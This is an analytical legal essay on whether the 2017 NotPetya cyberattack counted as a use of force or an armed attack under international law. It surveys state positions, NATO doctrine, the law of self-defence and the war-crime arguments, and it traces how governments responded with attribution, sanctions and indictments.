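On a strict view, NotPetya caused no damage, because damage means a physical change for the worse. This view draws a clear boundary. If lost function also counts, a government must decide how long a system has to be down and how hard it must be to restore, and a short outage at a bank might count as damage just as an explosion does. The broader view is based on effects, which should not depend on how the attacker caused them. A company that cannot use a computer is no better off because the casing is intact. Merck's insurance policies followed the broader view by counting the corruption of data as physical damage. But the parties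 had to write that definition into the contract, which suggests that the ordinary meaning was narrower.

Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer then teaching at the Naval War College, said in CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author* that almost all Western lawyers agreed a cyberattack meets the test if it causes death, injury or physical damage. He said they agreed less about attacks that permanently disable vital infrastructure without physically damaging it, as a wiper can, and had no consensus on attacks that cause only a temporary loss of function.

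NotPetya falls between the last two cases because it permanently destroyed data but left the computers repairable. The Manual's experts had faced the same problem when they discussed what counts as an "attack" in wartime. Most accepted loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts, but that majority was divided over whether having to reinstall the operating system was enough, as most of NotPetya's victims had to do.

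Governments have since moved towards the broader view. Schmitt and Pakkam cite ten states that accept loss of function as a form of damage, among them France, Germany, Iran and Australia, but all the statements they cite date from 2019 or later, so a victim in 2017 could not have pointed to them. The statements also include conditions that NotPetya might not meet. France excludes effects that are limited or reversible, and Ireland requires an impact comparable to that of a conventional armed assault.

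Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whose book on the use of force Schmitt and Pakkam quote, suggest a more exact test. A cyberattack without immediate physical harm could be an armed attack if it stops a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, cannot easily be reversed, and is the work of a state or an organised armed group. NotPetya meets the last condition and arguably the second. It fails the first because even in Ukraine the state kept working, although services were interrupted. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a teaching case about an attack on a power grid, the lack of destructive effects likewise weighs strongly against calling the operation an armed attack. So counting wiped computers as damaged would strengthen the claim that NotPetya was a use of force, but would not make it grave enough for self-defence.

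### What lawyers said at the time

The first legal opinion came from CCDCOE, the centre that had sponsored the Manual. On 30 June 2017, according to its news archive, it issued a release in which four of its researchers attributed NotPetya to a state and called for a joint international investigation. Security Affairs' *NATO CCD COE attributed the massive NotPetya attack to a 'state actor'* suggested that this finding could trigger a military response under Article 5, and Gizmodo ran the headline *NATO CCD COE Considering 'Petya' Malware a Potential Act of War*. The centre advises NATO members and cannot invoke Article 5 on the alliance's behalf. Its lawyer, Tomáš Minárik, had come close to concluding that NotPetya was not an act of war.

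The release said that under the Manual a state may use military means in self-defence only if a cyber incident has consequences comparable to an armed attack, ExecutiveGov reported. Minárik said that nobody had reported injury or physical damage. He also thought NotPetya was not a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself, such as foreign policy. Softpedia quoted him as seeing no "clear coercive element" directed at any government. But because the malware had struck important government systems, a state that launched it might have violated the victims' sovereignty, meaning their exclusive authority over their own territory. The victims could then respond with countermeasures.

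Schmitt reached a similar result less than two weeks later. In *The NotPetya cyber operation as a case study of international law*, a post on the legal blog EJIL:Talk!, Schmitt and Biller (2017) considered the legal consequences if a state, particularly Russia, proved to be responsible. According to CyberScoop, they argued that the attack on its own was too small to count even as a use of force. That rates the attack as less serious than the eight factors suggest, partly because the post came so early. Biller said there was little evidence yet of the malware's exact effects, and Merck had not published its losses.

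By February 2018 more of the facts were public, but the Estonian think tank ICDS still found it unclear whether NotPetya qualified as an armed attack. It listed serious economic impact, significant physical damage and the destruction of critical infrastructure as effects that might make a cyberattack qualify. If Ukraine judged the harm serious enough, ICDS wrote, it could respond with kinetic force, subject to conditions such as necessity and proportionality.

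This gives the victim's own judgement too much weight. The attacked state decides first, but other states and the International Court of Justice can reject its assessment. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the court held that the requirement of necessity leaves no room for discretion. ICDS made a stronger point when it observed that there had been no public discussion of whether attacks like this one were uses of force. The law in this area develops largely through what governments say and do, and governments had said almost nothing on that question.

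The fallback argument, that NotPetya breached sovereignty, was also contested. Schmitt held that malware violates the sovereignty of every country where it destroys data. But in 2018 Britain's attorney general disputed that international law contains any rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means (Schmitt 2020). States have also not agreed on how serious a remote operation must be to break such a rule, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, another teaching case.

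If Britain is right that there is no rule on sovereignty, and Minárik was right that nobody was being coerced, NotPetya would have violated international law against Britain only if it was a use of force. Britain's narrow view of sovereignty therefore gives it more reason to take a broad view of force, since otherwise it would have had no right even to countermeasures.

### The American view

The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify a forcible defence, so it sees no gap between what Article 2(4) forbids and what Article 51 allows a victim to resist. The main argument for this view is that if only grave attacks justified a forcible defence, an aggressor could keep launching small ones without facing a forcible reply. The main argument against it is that a low threshold lets minor clashes grow into wars. The Charter's drafters also used different words in the two articles,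 which suggests that they meant different things.

Schmitt and Pakkam call the American position an outlier and know of no other state that has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. The law still leaves some room for it. In the Nicaragua case, the court ruled that third states could not respond with armed force to lesser uses of force, but it declined to decide how the direct victim could respond. In the 2003 case, Judge Bruno Simma argued in a separate opinion that a victim could respond with limited military force.

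The American view would help a victim of NotPetya only if the victim had already shown that the attack was a use of force. The United States has said that cyber activities would probably count as one if they "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction". In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, compared the necessary physical damage to that of a bomb or a missile. NotPetya caused no such damage. An official could argue that "significant destruction" includes the destruction of data, but Koh's comparison weighs against that reading, and the word "proximately" would exclude most of the knock-on losses.

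If the United States had read its own standard that generously, it could have considered using force in self-defence under its own view of the law. Allies that follow the Nicaragua judgment would still have thought an armed response unlawful, and could not have joined one. The United States would also have had to meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality, like any other state.

### Could force have been necessary once the attack was over?

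Necessity means that the victim cannot stop an attack, or prevent an imminent one, without using force. Proportionality limits that force to the amount needed to do so. Both sides in the Nicaragua case accepted these conditions, and Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state disputes them. The response need not be of the same kind as the attack, so a state that suffers a cyberattack that qualifies as an armed attack may in principle respond with missiles.

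Neither condition fits easily with the events of 27 June 2017. The attackers distributed NotPetya through M.E.Doc for about three hours and twenty minutes. A victim who found the attackers' server in that time could have tried to disable it, which would have protected firms whose software had not yet checked for updates. Neither that nor a strike on a GRU building would have helped networks where the malware was already spreading by itself. Somebody wiped the attackers' machine that evening, leaving nothing to stop except the copies already inside companies.

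Delay alone would not have ruled out force. The Manual's experts allowed a victim time to identify its attacker and prepare a response. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, while the United States and Britain took nearly eight months to do so. But force must still be defensive, and by February 2018 the victims had restored or replaced their systems.

A government might instead have claimed to be preventing the next attack. Cisco Talos suspected that the attackers had other ways into Ukrainian networks. In October 2017 a program called BadRabbit struck the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport, and ICDS notes that Kaspersky blamed the same hackers. Most of the Manual's experts would let a state act first if an enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has endorsed that standard. The African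 Union's 55 members are more cautious and have called anticipatory self-defence controversial. Under either view, the expected attack must itself be an armed attack, and BadRabbit did much less harm than NotPetya.

Proportionality also prevents a government from using the $10 billion figure to justify a larger strike, because lawful force depends on what it takes to end an attack. A missile strike to punish Russia would have been an armed reprisal, which the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations forbids. The court in the Nicaragua case treated the declaration as evidence of customary law.

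Countermeasures raise a milder version of the same problem. Most of the experts behind the Manual's first edition thought that a state could not begin them after the wrongful act had ended. However, a wrongdoer also owes reparation, and the victim states could have used countermeasures to seek it.

### Ukraine and the bystanders

Ukraine's right to defend itself already rested on the Russian invasion of 2014, so it did not need NotPetya to qualify as an armed attack. During an armed conflict, each side may attack the other's military objectives within the laws of war, and these can include a building where military hackers work. Ukraine's decision whether to strike Unit 74455 therefore depended on its military means and the risk of a wider war, and hardly at all on the malware's legal category.

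Ukraine also had the best case if anyone wanted to classify the attack. The Manual's experts would let a victim combine related operations by the same attacker, even if each is too small on its own. Ukraine could have counted the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 and the attack on its treasury alongside NotPetya. In February 2018 the White House described the malware as "part of the Kremlin's ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2018).

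Denmark, France and the United States had no such history with the attackers, and each would have had to show that it had itself suffered an armed attack. Most of the Manual's experts thought that when a cyberattack on one country spreads to a second, the second can act in self-defence only if the effects there are grave enough by themselves. On that view, no government could count other countries' losses toward its own claim. The known losses came to hours of national output in Denmark and minutes in the United States.

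It is less clear how Russia's intentions towards these countries affect the legal test. Most of the experts considered intent irrelevant to whether an armed attack has occurred, because the test concerns scale and effects. Australia, however, considers what consequences the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected, and by that standard Demers's remark that the spread was "entirely foreseeable" counts against Russia.

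The International Court of Justice has looked for evidence of a specific intent to harm the state claiming self-defence. In the 2003 case, the United States relied partly on damage that a mine had done to a tanker in the Persian Gulf. The court noted that nobody had shown that the mine was laid specifically to harm that ship or other American vessels. A mine damages any ship that hits it, and NotPetya was similarly indiscriminate.

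The mines in the Nicaragua case are also a useful parallel, because they endangered foreign ships as well as Nicaraguan ones. The judges treated the mining as an infringement of the freedom of communications and maritime commerce, and found that laying mines without warning breached basic humanitarian principles. They did not need to decide whether a country whose ship struck a mine could defend itself by force, but their reasoning shows that harm to bystanders can be unlawful even when the attacker did not choose them as targets.

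Lack of intent would therefore not have excused Russia, although it would have given Russia's lawyers an argument. It matters more to necessity, because a state that never meant to hit Denmark has less reason to attack it again. That makes it harder for Denmark to argue that only force would keep it safe.

The bystanders could also have helped Ukraine through collective self-defence, if Ukraine had declared itself the victim of an armed attack and asked for their help. The invasion would have been a much better ground for that request than the malware. Article 5 did not oblige the bystanders to help, because Ukraine was not a NATO member.

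### The war-crime argument

Schmitt and Biller claimed that NotPetya was probably a war crime. A war crime does not have to be an armed attack under the Charter, but it does require an armed conflict, and one already existed between Russia and Ukraine. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects and weapons that the user cannot aim at a military target. Biller told CyberScoop that NotPetya broke both rules if it qualified as an "attack" at all. He said it did not matter that nobody had died, because aiming a bomb at a hospital is a war crime even if the bomb misses.

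Power companies and airports, which were among the victims, sometimes serve military purposes, and a commander may lawfully attack them if this brings a military advantage. Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence of such an advantage here, and they thought that banks, news organisations and civilian health networks would rarely be legitimate targets. The M.E.Doc backdoor strengthens their case, because the attackers could have used the registration numbers it collected to learn that they were inside civilian businesses.

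Most of these protections apply only to "attacks", meaning operations that cause injury, death or damage, so the argument again depends on whether a wiped computer counts as damaged. Lawyers who think it doesn't can still call NotPetya reckless, but they have little basis for calling it a war crime. The argument is also hard to extend to the bystanders. Russia was not in an armed conflict with Denmark, and a comment in ICC Forum's *Distinguishing Cyberwarfare in the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that an operation that affects only computer systems is unlikely to start one in law.

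Individuals can be tried for a war crime, but the crime gives no state a new right to use force. The natural venue for a trial is the International Criminal Court (ICC). A contribution to ICC Forum's *The Cyberwarfare Question*, an online debate about the court's law, argues that the court can and should prosecute those behind NotPetya. It relies on the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which covers extensive destruction of property without military necessity in Article 8(2)(a)(iv) and intentional attacks on civilian objects in Article 8(2)(b)(ii). Ukraine was not a party to the treaty in 2017, but it had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from February 2014 onwards. Prosecutors would still have to persuade the judges that erasing data destroys property or amounts to an attack.

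The ICC has since shown more interest in cyber operations, though it has not publicly charged anyone over NotPetya. Its prosecutor opened an investigation into the war in Ukraine in March 2022, covering a period that includes June 2017. In 2023 the prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that his office would examine cyber operations that might breach the Rome Statute. By mid-2024 his staff were reportedly looking at Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure, and in 2025 the office invited comments on a draft policy on crimes committed or assisted by cyber means. The arrest warrants the court announced in 2023 and 2024 for Russian officials and commanders concerned the deportation of children and missile strikes on the power grid.

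## Where do states now draw the line, and can economic loss cross it?

Several governments now accept that the economic damage from a cyberattack could make it a use of force, and France accepts that such damage could make it an armed attack. They published these views after 2017, and the harm they describe is worse than anything NotPetya did outside Ukraine.

Governments' written views carry legal weight because states make international law. They do this by signing treaties, or by following a practice in the belief that the law requires it, which creates customary law. Cyber operations are usually secret, so outsiders rarely see the practice. Schmitt and Pakkam treat a government's published position as evidence of what it believes the law requires.

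Estimates of how many governments have taken a position vary with the method of counting. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 32 countries and two organisations, the African Union and the European Union, when it announced *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in the Cyberspace*. A Council of Europe document gives 35 countries. An opinion article in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, put the total above 100, a figure that is plausible only if it includes every member of the two organisations.

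### Positions on harm without physical damage

The table shows what governments have written about harm without physical damage. Most of the wording comes from national statements that the United Nations published together in July 2021. The rest comes from Schmitt and Pakkam's survey and two CCDCOE reference pages, *Scenario 17* and *Self defence*.

| Government | Use of force | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|
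| France (2019) | Possible without physical damage, depending on several criteria | "Considerable physical or economic damage" |
| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot rule out "a very serious financial or economic impact" | "No international consensus" on grave but non-material harm |
| Finland (2020) | No established definition; consequences decide | Whether the collapse of a financial system counts "merits further consideration" |
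| Norway (2021) | "Widespread economic effects and destabilisation" may qualify | An operation that "severely damages or disables" critical infrastructure or state functions may qualify |
| Singapore (2021) | Depends on effects, origin, target and degree of intrusion | "Sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure |
| Italy (2021) | Does not rule out interruption of essential services | "Disruption in critical infrastructure functioning" |
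| Germany (2021) | Effects matter more than means | "Comparable to traditional kinetic armed attack in scale and effect" |
| Switzerland (2021) | No specific statement on economic harm | Death, serious injury or "extensive material damage to objects" |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Effects like those of physical force | Scale and effects equivalent to those of a kinetic armed attack |
| United States (2021) | "Death, injury, or significant destruction" | Same threshold |
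| Denmark (2023) | Cannot rule out "significant economic damage" from a malfunctioning financial system | A use of force of sufficient scale and effects |
| African Union (2024) | Effects "comparable to those of a conventional act of violence" | Only the gravest uses of force |

Norway goes furthest on the use of force. Its examples include encrypting viruses that disrupt a power grid or the banking system, and an operation that destroys stocks of Covid-19 vaccine. The Dutch and Danish governments commit themselves to less, saying only that they "cannot rule out" that economic harm could count as force. The Dutch statement quotes a 2011 report in which two advisory bodies said that force must have a real or potential physical impact, but it then leaves room for a different answer where a cyber operation causes grave economic harm.

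France is the only government in the table that names economic damage as a possible armed attack. Its defence ministry gave the example of a failure of critical infrastructure that could "paralyse whole swathes of the country's activity", trigger technological or ecological disasters and claim many victims. Schmitt and Pakkam read the position as covering economic harm alone, but the example gives a cautious lawyer reason to doubt that France would act on financial losses without some physical catastrophe. Officials in many other countries have told one of the two scholars that they share France's concern, but their governments have not put it in writing.

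Other governments draw the line close to physical destruction. When the United States first set out its view in 2012, its examples were a nuclear meltdown, a flood from an opened dam and aircraft crashes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is disabling a reactor's cooling system, causing serious damage and loss of life.

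Germany applies different standards in war and peace. During an armed conflict, it accepts that a cyber operation can be an "attack" without causing physical damage, because harm to stored information is enough. It also regards viruses designed to spread their harm uncontrollably as indiscriminate and therefore unlawful in war, a description that fits NotPetya. For a cyber operation to justify self-defence, however, Germany requires it to be comparable to a conventional armed attack.

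Britain and Switzerland judge economic attacks under the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Britain has said that undermining the stability of another state's financial system could breach that ban. Switzerland has said the same of a cyber operation that paralyses a "systemically relevant" company. In either case, the victim could take countermeasures but not use force.

### Positions from 2025 and 2026

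More countries have recently stated their views, but they have added few new arguments about force. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea all published positions before a UN working group on cyber security held its last session in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade said in *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) that the changes to its 2020 statement dealt with collective countermeasures, the laws of war and due diligence, which is a state's duty to act against harmful operations launched from its territory. Thailand's government stressed that an operation can break international law without amounting to force, according to the CADE article, which Digital Watch also carried.

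ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey of NATO members by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, a current and a former lawyer at CCDCOE. They found that 17 of the 32 allies had published positions of their own, including Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. Ten more had stated a position only through a declaration that the EU adopted in November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing.

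Kasper and Veersalu also found that many allies would weigh severe non-physical consequences, including economic harm, when deciding whether an operation was a use of force. This is the best evidence that states' positions have shifted since NotPetya. They warn that the positions differ in detail and that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

Outside NATO there is less sign of change. The National reports that negotiators dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force after objections. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), said that "the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken" and warned that artificial intelligence was making cyberattacks and conflicts between countries more likely. These warnings do not settle when a victim may reply with force.

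### Why an embargo is not force

The governments that drafted the UN Charter knew that economic pressure could do great harm. In 1941 Japan had named the severing of economic relations among its reasons for going to war with the United States and Britain. The delegations in 1945 still rejected Brazil's proposal to ban economic pressure along with force.

The Charter's text reflects that choice. Its preamble uses the term "armed force", and Article 41 lists the interruption of trade among the measures the Security Council can order without using armed force. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice likewise found that the United States did not breach even the customary rule against intervention when it cut its purchases of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo.

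The practical reason is that a state may normally choose its trading partners. If refusing to trade counted as force, most embargoes would be unlawful without the Security Council's approval. A severe embargo might also entitle its target to respond with military force, which would bring back much of the old doctrine of casus belli.

An embargo withholds goods or money that the state imposing it controls, while a wiper such as NotPetya destroys other people's property inside another country. The target of an embargo can look for other suppliers, but NotPetya's victims could not restore a wiped network by changing suppliers. In that respect the malware resembled arson more than a sanction, so a lawyer could call it force without claiming that economic pressure in general is force.

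But this distinction is hard to reconcile with the test governments have adopted. The Dutch government says that the effects of an operation decide whether it is force, "not the manner in which those effects are achieved". If only the effects matter, an embargo and a virus that each cost a country $10 billion should fall into the same category. To keep them apart, a government has to treat the destruction of the data as an effect in its own right, and the lost money as a measure of how serious it was. The argument that economic harm can make an operation a use of force then depends again on whether wiping a computer counts as damaging it.

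The Tallinn Manual weighs several factors together to judge whether a cyberattack counts as force. Its experts thought other states might see a crippling cyberattack on a national economy as force, even though sanctions are normally lawful. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of self-defence, doubted that purely financial losses could amount to an armed attack, but thought the case for calling it one would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

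*Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, a note in the University of Colorado's law review, argues that the bans on force and intervention should both cover economic harm, because the present rules leave poorer states exposed. CCDCOE acknowledges that one could also argue that the meaning of "force" can change with time, since it is a general term in a permanent treaty. But as of 2022, CCDCOE found only limited support for this reading in state practice, and no victim of a non-destructive attack on critical infrastructure had called it a use of force.

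### NotPetya under the most permissive positions

Norway's position gives Ukraine a good argument that NotPetya was a use of force. Norway says that a cyber operation "may" qualify if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation. NotPetya interrupted banks, power companies and transport, and its economic effects were widespread in the ordinary sense. The White House described it as part of an effort to destabilise the country. Because Norway says only "may", Ukraine would still have had to persuade other governments.

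Denmark and the United States have weak cases under the same standard. Maersk's loss was large for one company, but it did not destabilise Denmark, and Denmark's own example concerns the financial system rather than a shipping line. Merck's case comes closest to Norway's example of vaccine stocks, since the company had to borrow doses of Gardasil from an American stockpile. The malware is known to have interrupted production, but not to have destroyed a national supply.

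An armed attack is harder to establish, even on the French position. Ukraine could argue that the malware briefly paralysed "whole swathes" of its activity, but France excludes limited or reversible effects, and Ukraine restored most of the affected services within days. For the same reason, NotPetya falls short of Singapore's "sustained and long-term outage". France could not have met its own standard either, since Saint-Gobain's lost sales of about €250 million were roughly a hundredth of one per cent of French GDP.

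Outside Ukraine, the losses would have had to be many times larger to make a serious case for an armed attack. To match Ukraine's estimated loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP, the United States would have had to lose about $98 billion, nearly ten times the White House's estimate for the whole world. Denmark would have had to lose about $1.7 billion, more than five times what Maersk reported. Even then, it is doubtful whether a loss on Ukraine's scale amounts to an armed attack.

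The rule against intervention doesn't fit much better. Maersk is arguably the sort of company Switzerland had in mind, but the attack lacked the coercion that the rule requires. The bystanders' strongest claim was that the attack violated their sovereignty. Norway says that encrypting viruses may violate another state's sovereignty if they make data unusable for a substantial time, whether the computers belong to the government or to a private firm.

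CCDCOE's lawyers reach a similar result in *Scenario 17*, a teaching case that lists NotPetya among its real-life examples. In the scenario, a foreign military unit uses ransomware against hospitals, trains and court filing systems. The lawyers think this is probably not a use of force, because the harm is mainly economic and the computers suffer no lasting physical damage. They find a violation of sovereignty but no coercion. NotPetya destroyed data rather than locking it, so the case for calling it a use of force is somewhat stronger.

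### When small attacks add up

Most cyberattacks are too small to be armed attacks, but several against the same country may together qualify. The Tallinn Manual's experts require convincing evidence that the incidents are related and that one attacker, or several working together, carried them out. The combined scale and effects must also reach the level of an armed attack.

France and Singapore have adopted this approach, known as aggregation, and Schmitt and Pakkam report that every state that has addressed the question agrees with it. The International Court of Justice has not rejected it. In the 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the court found that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together, which implies that a graver series might.

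Singapore would also count cyberattacks together with physical ones, and Australia accepts that cyber activity may reach the threshold "in combination with a physical operation". This matters for hybrid attacks, which mix hacking with sabotage, disinformation or other hostile acts. A state could not count lawful acts such as ordinary propaganda, but it could argue that data-wiping malware and an explosion at a rail depot were parts of one attack.

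Aggregation would also help a victim show that force was necessary. A single attack that is over leaves little for force to stop, but a continuing campaign is evidence that more attacks will follow. Ukraine could point to such a campaign by Unit 74455.

The bystander countries had much less other harm to combine with NotPetya's. US prosecutors also accuse officers of that unit of hacking Emmanuel Macron's party before the French election of 2017, so France could point to two operations by the same attacker within a few months. But a leak of campaign emails and Saint-Gobain's lost sales do not resemble the effects of a bombardment. Aggregation adds up only harm that already counts, so combining the two operations would not make them equivalent to physical destruction.

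The approach could also let a government tolerate small attacks for years and then cite them all when it wants to fight. The main safeguard is the condition of necessity, since old incidents cannot justify force unless the campaign is continuing or another grave attack is imminent.

Britain applies a milder version of the argument to countermeasures. It says that because a cyber operation may begin and end almost at once, a wider pattern of activity might constitute a wrongful act that justifies a response. A victim of repeated wiper attacks could rely on this without claiming that anyone had used force.

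### NATO's position since 2014

At their summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO leaders declared that cyber defence was part of collective defence. They also said that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide case by case whether a cyberattack justified invoking Article 5. They published no threshold. When NotPetya hit companies in several allied countries nearly three years later, the allies did not invoke the article.

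NATO has since explained its reasoning in more detail in its doctrine for cyberspace operations, issued in January 2020. The doctrine lists factors that commanders and lawyers might consider, including interference with critical infrastructure and whether the effects can be reversed. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) presents the doctrine as an expression of the allies' legal views. Under the reversibility factor, the case for calling NotPetya an armed attack is stronger where data was permanently lost than where companies had backups.

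At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders recognised that the combined impact of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. Their Vilnius communiqué of July 2023 said more directly that "a single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach that level and lead the North Atlantic Council to invoke Article 5. The wording leaves open whether the allies may combine losses in several countries, which most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would not allow.

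Invoking Article 5 would not commit the allies to a military response. The treaty requires each of them to take "such action as it deems necessary", which might mean technical help or sanctions. According to the Atlantic Council, NATO does not conduct offensive cyber operations and relies on its members' capabilities. Finabel's *The potential consequences of cyberattacks under NATO's Article 5* identifies a further obstacle, the difficulty of proving that a state was behind an attack that private hackers appear to have carried out.

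Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after an Iranian cyberattack in 2022, but did not. On 13 July 2026, in the *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), the allies condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against members and partners and called them "a threat to Allied security". That phrase is stronger than a complaint about crime, but a threat to security is not an armed attack and does not by itself create a right to use force.

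NATO is reviewing its 2020 doctrine, which predates most of its members' legal positions. Kasper and Veersalu suggest that the alliance could adopt a common position based on the points where its members' positions agree.

### Should the threshold be public?

The main argument for keeping the threshold vague is that an attacker who knew exactly where it lay could operate just below it. If NATO announced that a certain loss would trigger Article 5, its leaders would also have to respond to any attack that crossed the line or show that the promise was empty. Because attribution takes months, a government might face that choice before it was sure who was responsible.

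Agreement on a precise rule would also be difficult. The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, France counts economic damage in deciding whether an attack qualifies, and five allies have published no view. A case-by-case formula lets them all remain in one alliance without first settling the legal dispute.

However, a threshold that nobody knows may not deter anyone. Britain argues that clearer limits on lawful conduct reduce the risk of miscalculation and make the consequences of crossing them plainer. The United States has likewise said that states need to understand which activities others would treat as violations of the ban on force. NotPetya is weak evidence for this argument. Allied ambiguity did not prevent the attack, but a published threshold might not have either, especially if the attackers were thinking only about Ukraine.

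An undefined rule also worries states outside the alliance, because it lets a powerful victim decide after the event that it has suffered an armed attack. On 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya, Cuba's representative in a UN expert group objected to applying the right of self-defence to cyber operations, warning that "the interests of the most powerful States would always prevail". His conclusion goes too far, since a state that suffers mass casualties from malware needs the same right to defend itself as one that suffers them from bombs. But it is easier to hold a government to a standard it has explained in advance.

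A dollar threshold would work poorly because a loss that is serious for Ukraine would be trivial for the United States. A threshold set as a percentage of GDP would account for that difference, but no government could calculate the loss in the days after an attack, and estimates of NotPetya's cost still vary widely.

Published examples are more useful than a numerical threshold or a bare promise to decide case by case. Norway and Singapore already give examples such as banks, power grids and telecommunications, and Singapore adds that the outage must be long. NATO could adopt similar examples and still leave the final decision to the Council. An attacker would not know how many days without power the allies would tolerate, but it would know that a long blackout could bring an armed response even if nothing had exploded.

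## What did governments do instead of using force?

Governments publicly accused Russia, imposed sanctions and charged six of its military officers. Ukraine blamed Russia within four days of the attack. Its Western partners did so after 233 days, and the criminal charges came after more than three years. No government called NotPetya a use of force, an armed attack or an act of war, although Denmark's defence minister came close.

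| Date | Days after the attack | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2017 | 1 | NATO's secretary general says that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5 |
| 1 July 2017 | 4 | Ukraine's security service blames Russia's special services |
| 15–16 February 2018 | 233–234 | Six governments blame Russia |
| 15 March 2018 | 261 | The United States imposes sanctions on Russia's intelligence agencies |
| 16 April 2018 | 293 | EU ministers condemn the attack |
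| 17 May 2019 | 689 | The EU creates a legal basis for sanctions over cyberattacks |
| 30 July 2020 | 1,129 | The EU imposes sanctions on Unit 74455 |
| 15 October 2020 | 1,206 | A US grand jury indicts six officers of Unit 74455 |

### The first week

The day after the attack, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, gave a press conference before a meeting of defence ministers. When a Euronews reporter asked what NATO was doing to protect its members, Stoltenberg replied that the allies were strengthening their networks and had "decided that a cyber attack can trigger Article 5", according to NATO's transcript. The allies had made that decision in 2014, and Stoltenberg did not say that NotPetya qualified. Euronews (2017) ran the remark beside its news of crippled ports and a stopped chocolate factory, where it could read like a warning to the attacker. Asked what NATO could do for Ukraine,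 Stoltenberg pointed to a trust fund that paid for technical help with cyber defence.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said on 30 June that it had seized equipment in May and June that Russian agents had used for cyberattacks. The next day it accused Russia of carrying out NotPetya. Its main argument, quoted in RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*, was that the hackers who had struck Ukraine's financial system, transport and power grid in December 2016 were also behind the new attack. The SBU credited part of the evidence to foreign antivirus companies. According to LB.ua's *Ukrainian security service blames Petya virus on Russia* (2017), it also argued that the payment system was too primitive for a criminal who wanted money, and described the malware as cover for "a large-scale attack targeting Ukraine".

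Ukraine was fighting Russia at the time, so other governments had reason to check the claim for themselves. Their later findings supported it.

### The joint accusation of February 2018

On 15 February 2018 Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, and the United States did the same later that day. Denmark, Canada and New Zealand joined them, and Australia followed on the 16th. All but Denmark belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that shares signals intelligence. France did not join, although the French company Saint-Gobain had lost about €250 million in sales.

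In a four-sentence statement, the White House blamed "the Russian military" for "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised "international consequences" for this "reckless and indiscriminate" act. Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reports that a national security official, asked what those consequences would be, replied only, "We are not going to forecast our moves." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018) points out that none of the other governments made such a promise about NotPetya. Britain spoke only in general terms of "imposing costs on those who would seek to do us harm".

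Britain was the most open about how it had reached its conclusion. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* separates the technical assessment from the ministers' decision. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers then took "the broader context" into account and held the Kremlin responsible. The distinction makes little legal difference, because a state answers for its armed forces whether or not its leaders approved the operation.

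Canada was more cautious. Its signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), found that "actors in Russia" had developed the malware, which leaves open who released it and whether they worked for the government. It also grouped the attack with "reckless and destructive criminal activities". The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", a phrase that could cover hired hackers as well as serving officers. New Zealand relied on its partners' finding. Its signals agency, GCSB, supported them in "calling out this sort of reckless and malicious cyber activity" in *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, though it knew of no direct damage at home.

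Denmark's defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, used the strongest language. In Fox News' *US, UK blame Russia for 2017 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018), he calls the damage deliberate and says that people should compare NotPetya with "a military attack". The legal test for an armed attack starts with a similar comparison, between the effects of malware and those of conventional weapons, so his remark could have been the first step towards a claim of self-defence. But Denmark did not ask for help under Article 5, even though he was speaking at a meeting of NATO defence ministers, an obvious place to do so.

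The British defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, spoke of a "new era of warfare" and accused Russia of "ripping up the rulebook" (Fortune, 2018). But he was describing a mixture of conventional military power and cyberattacks, and the Foreign Office did not mention war or force in its formal accusation.

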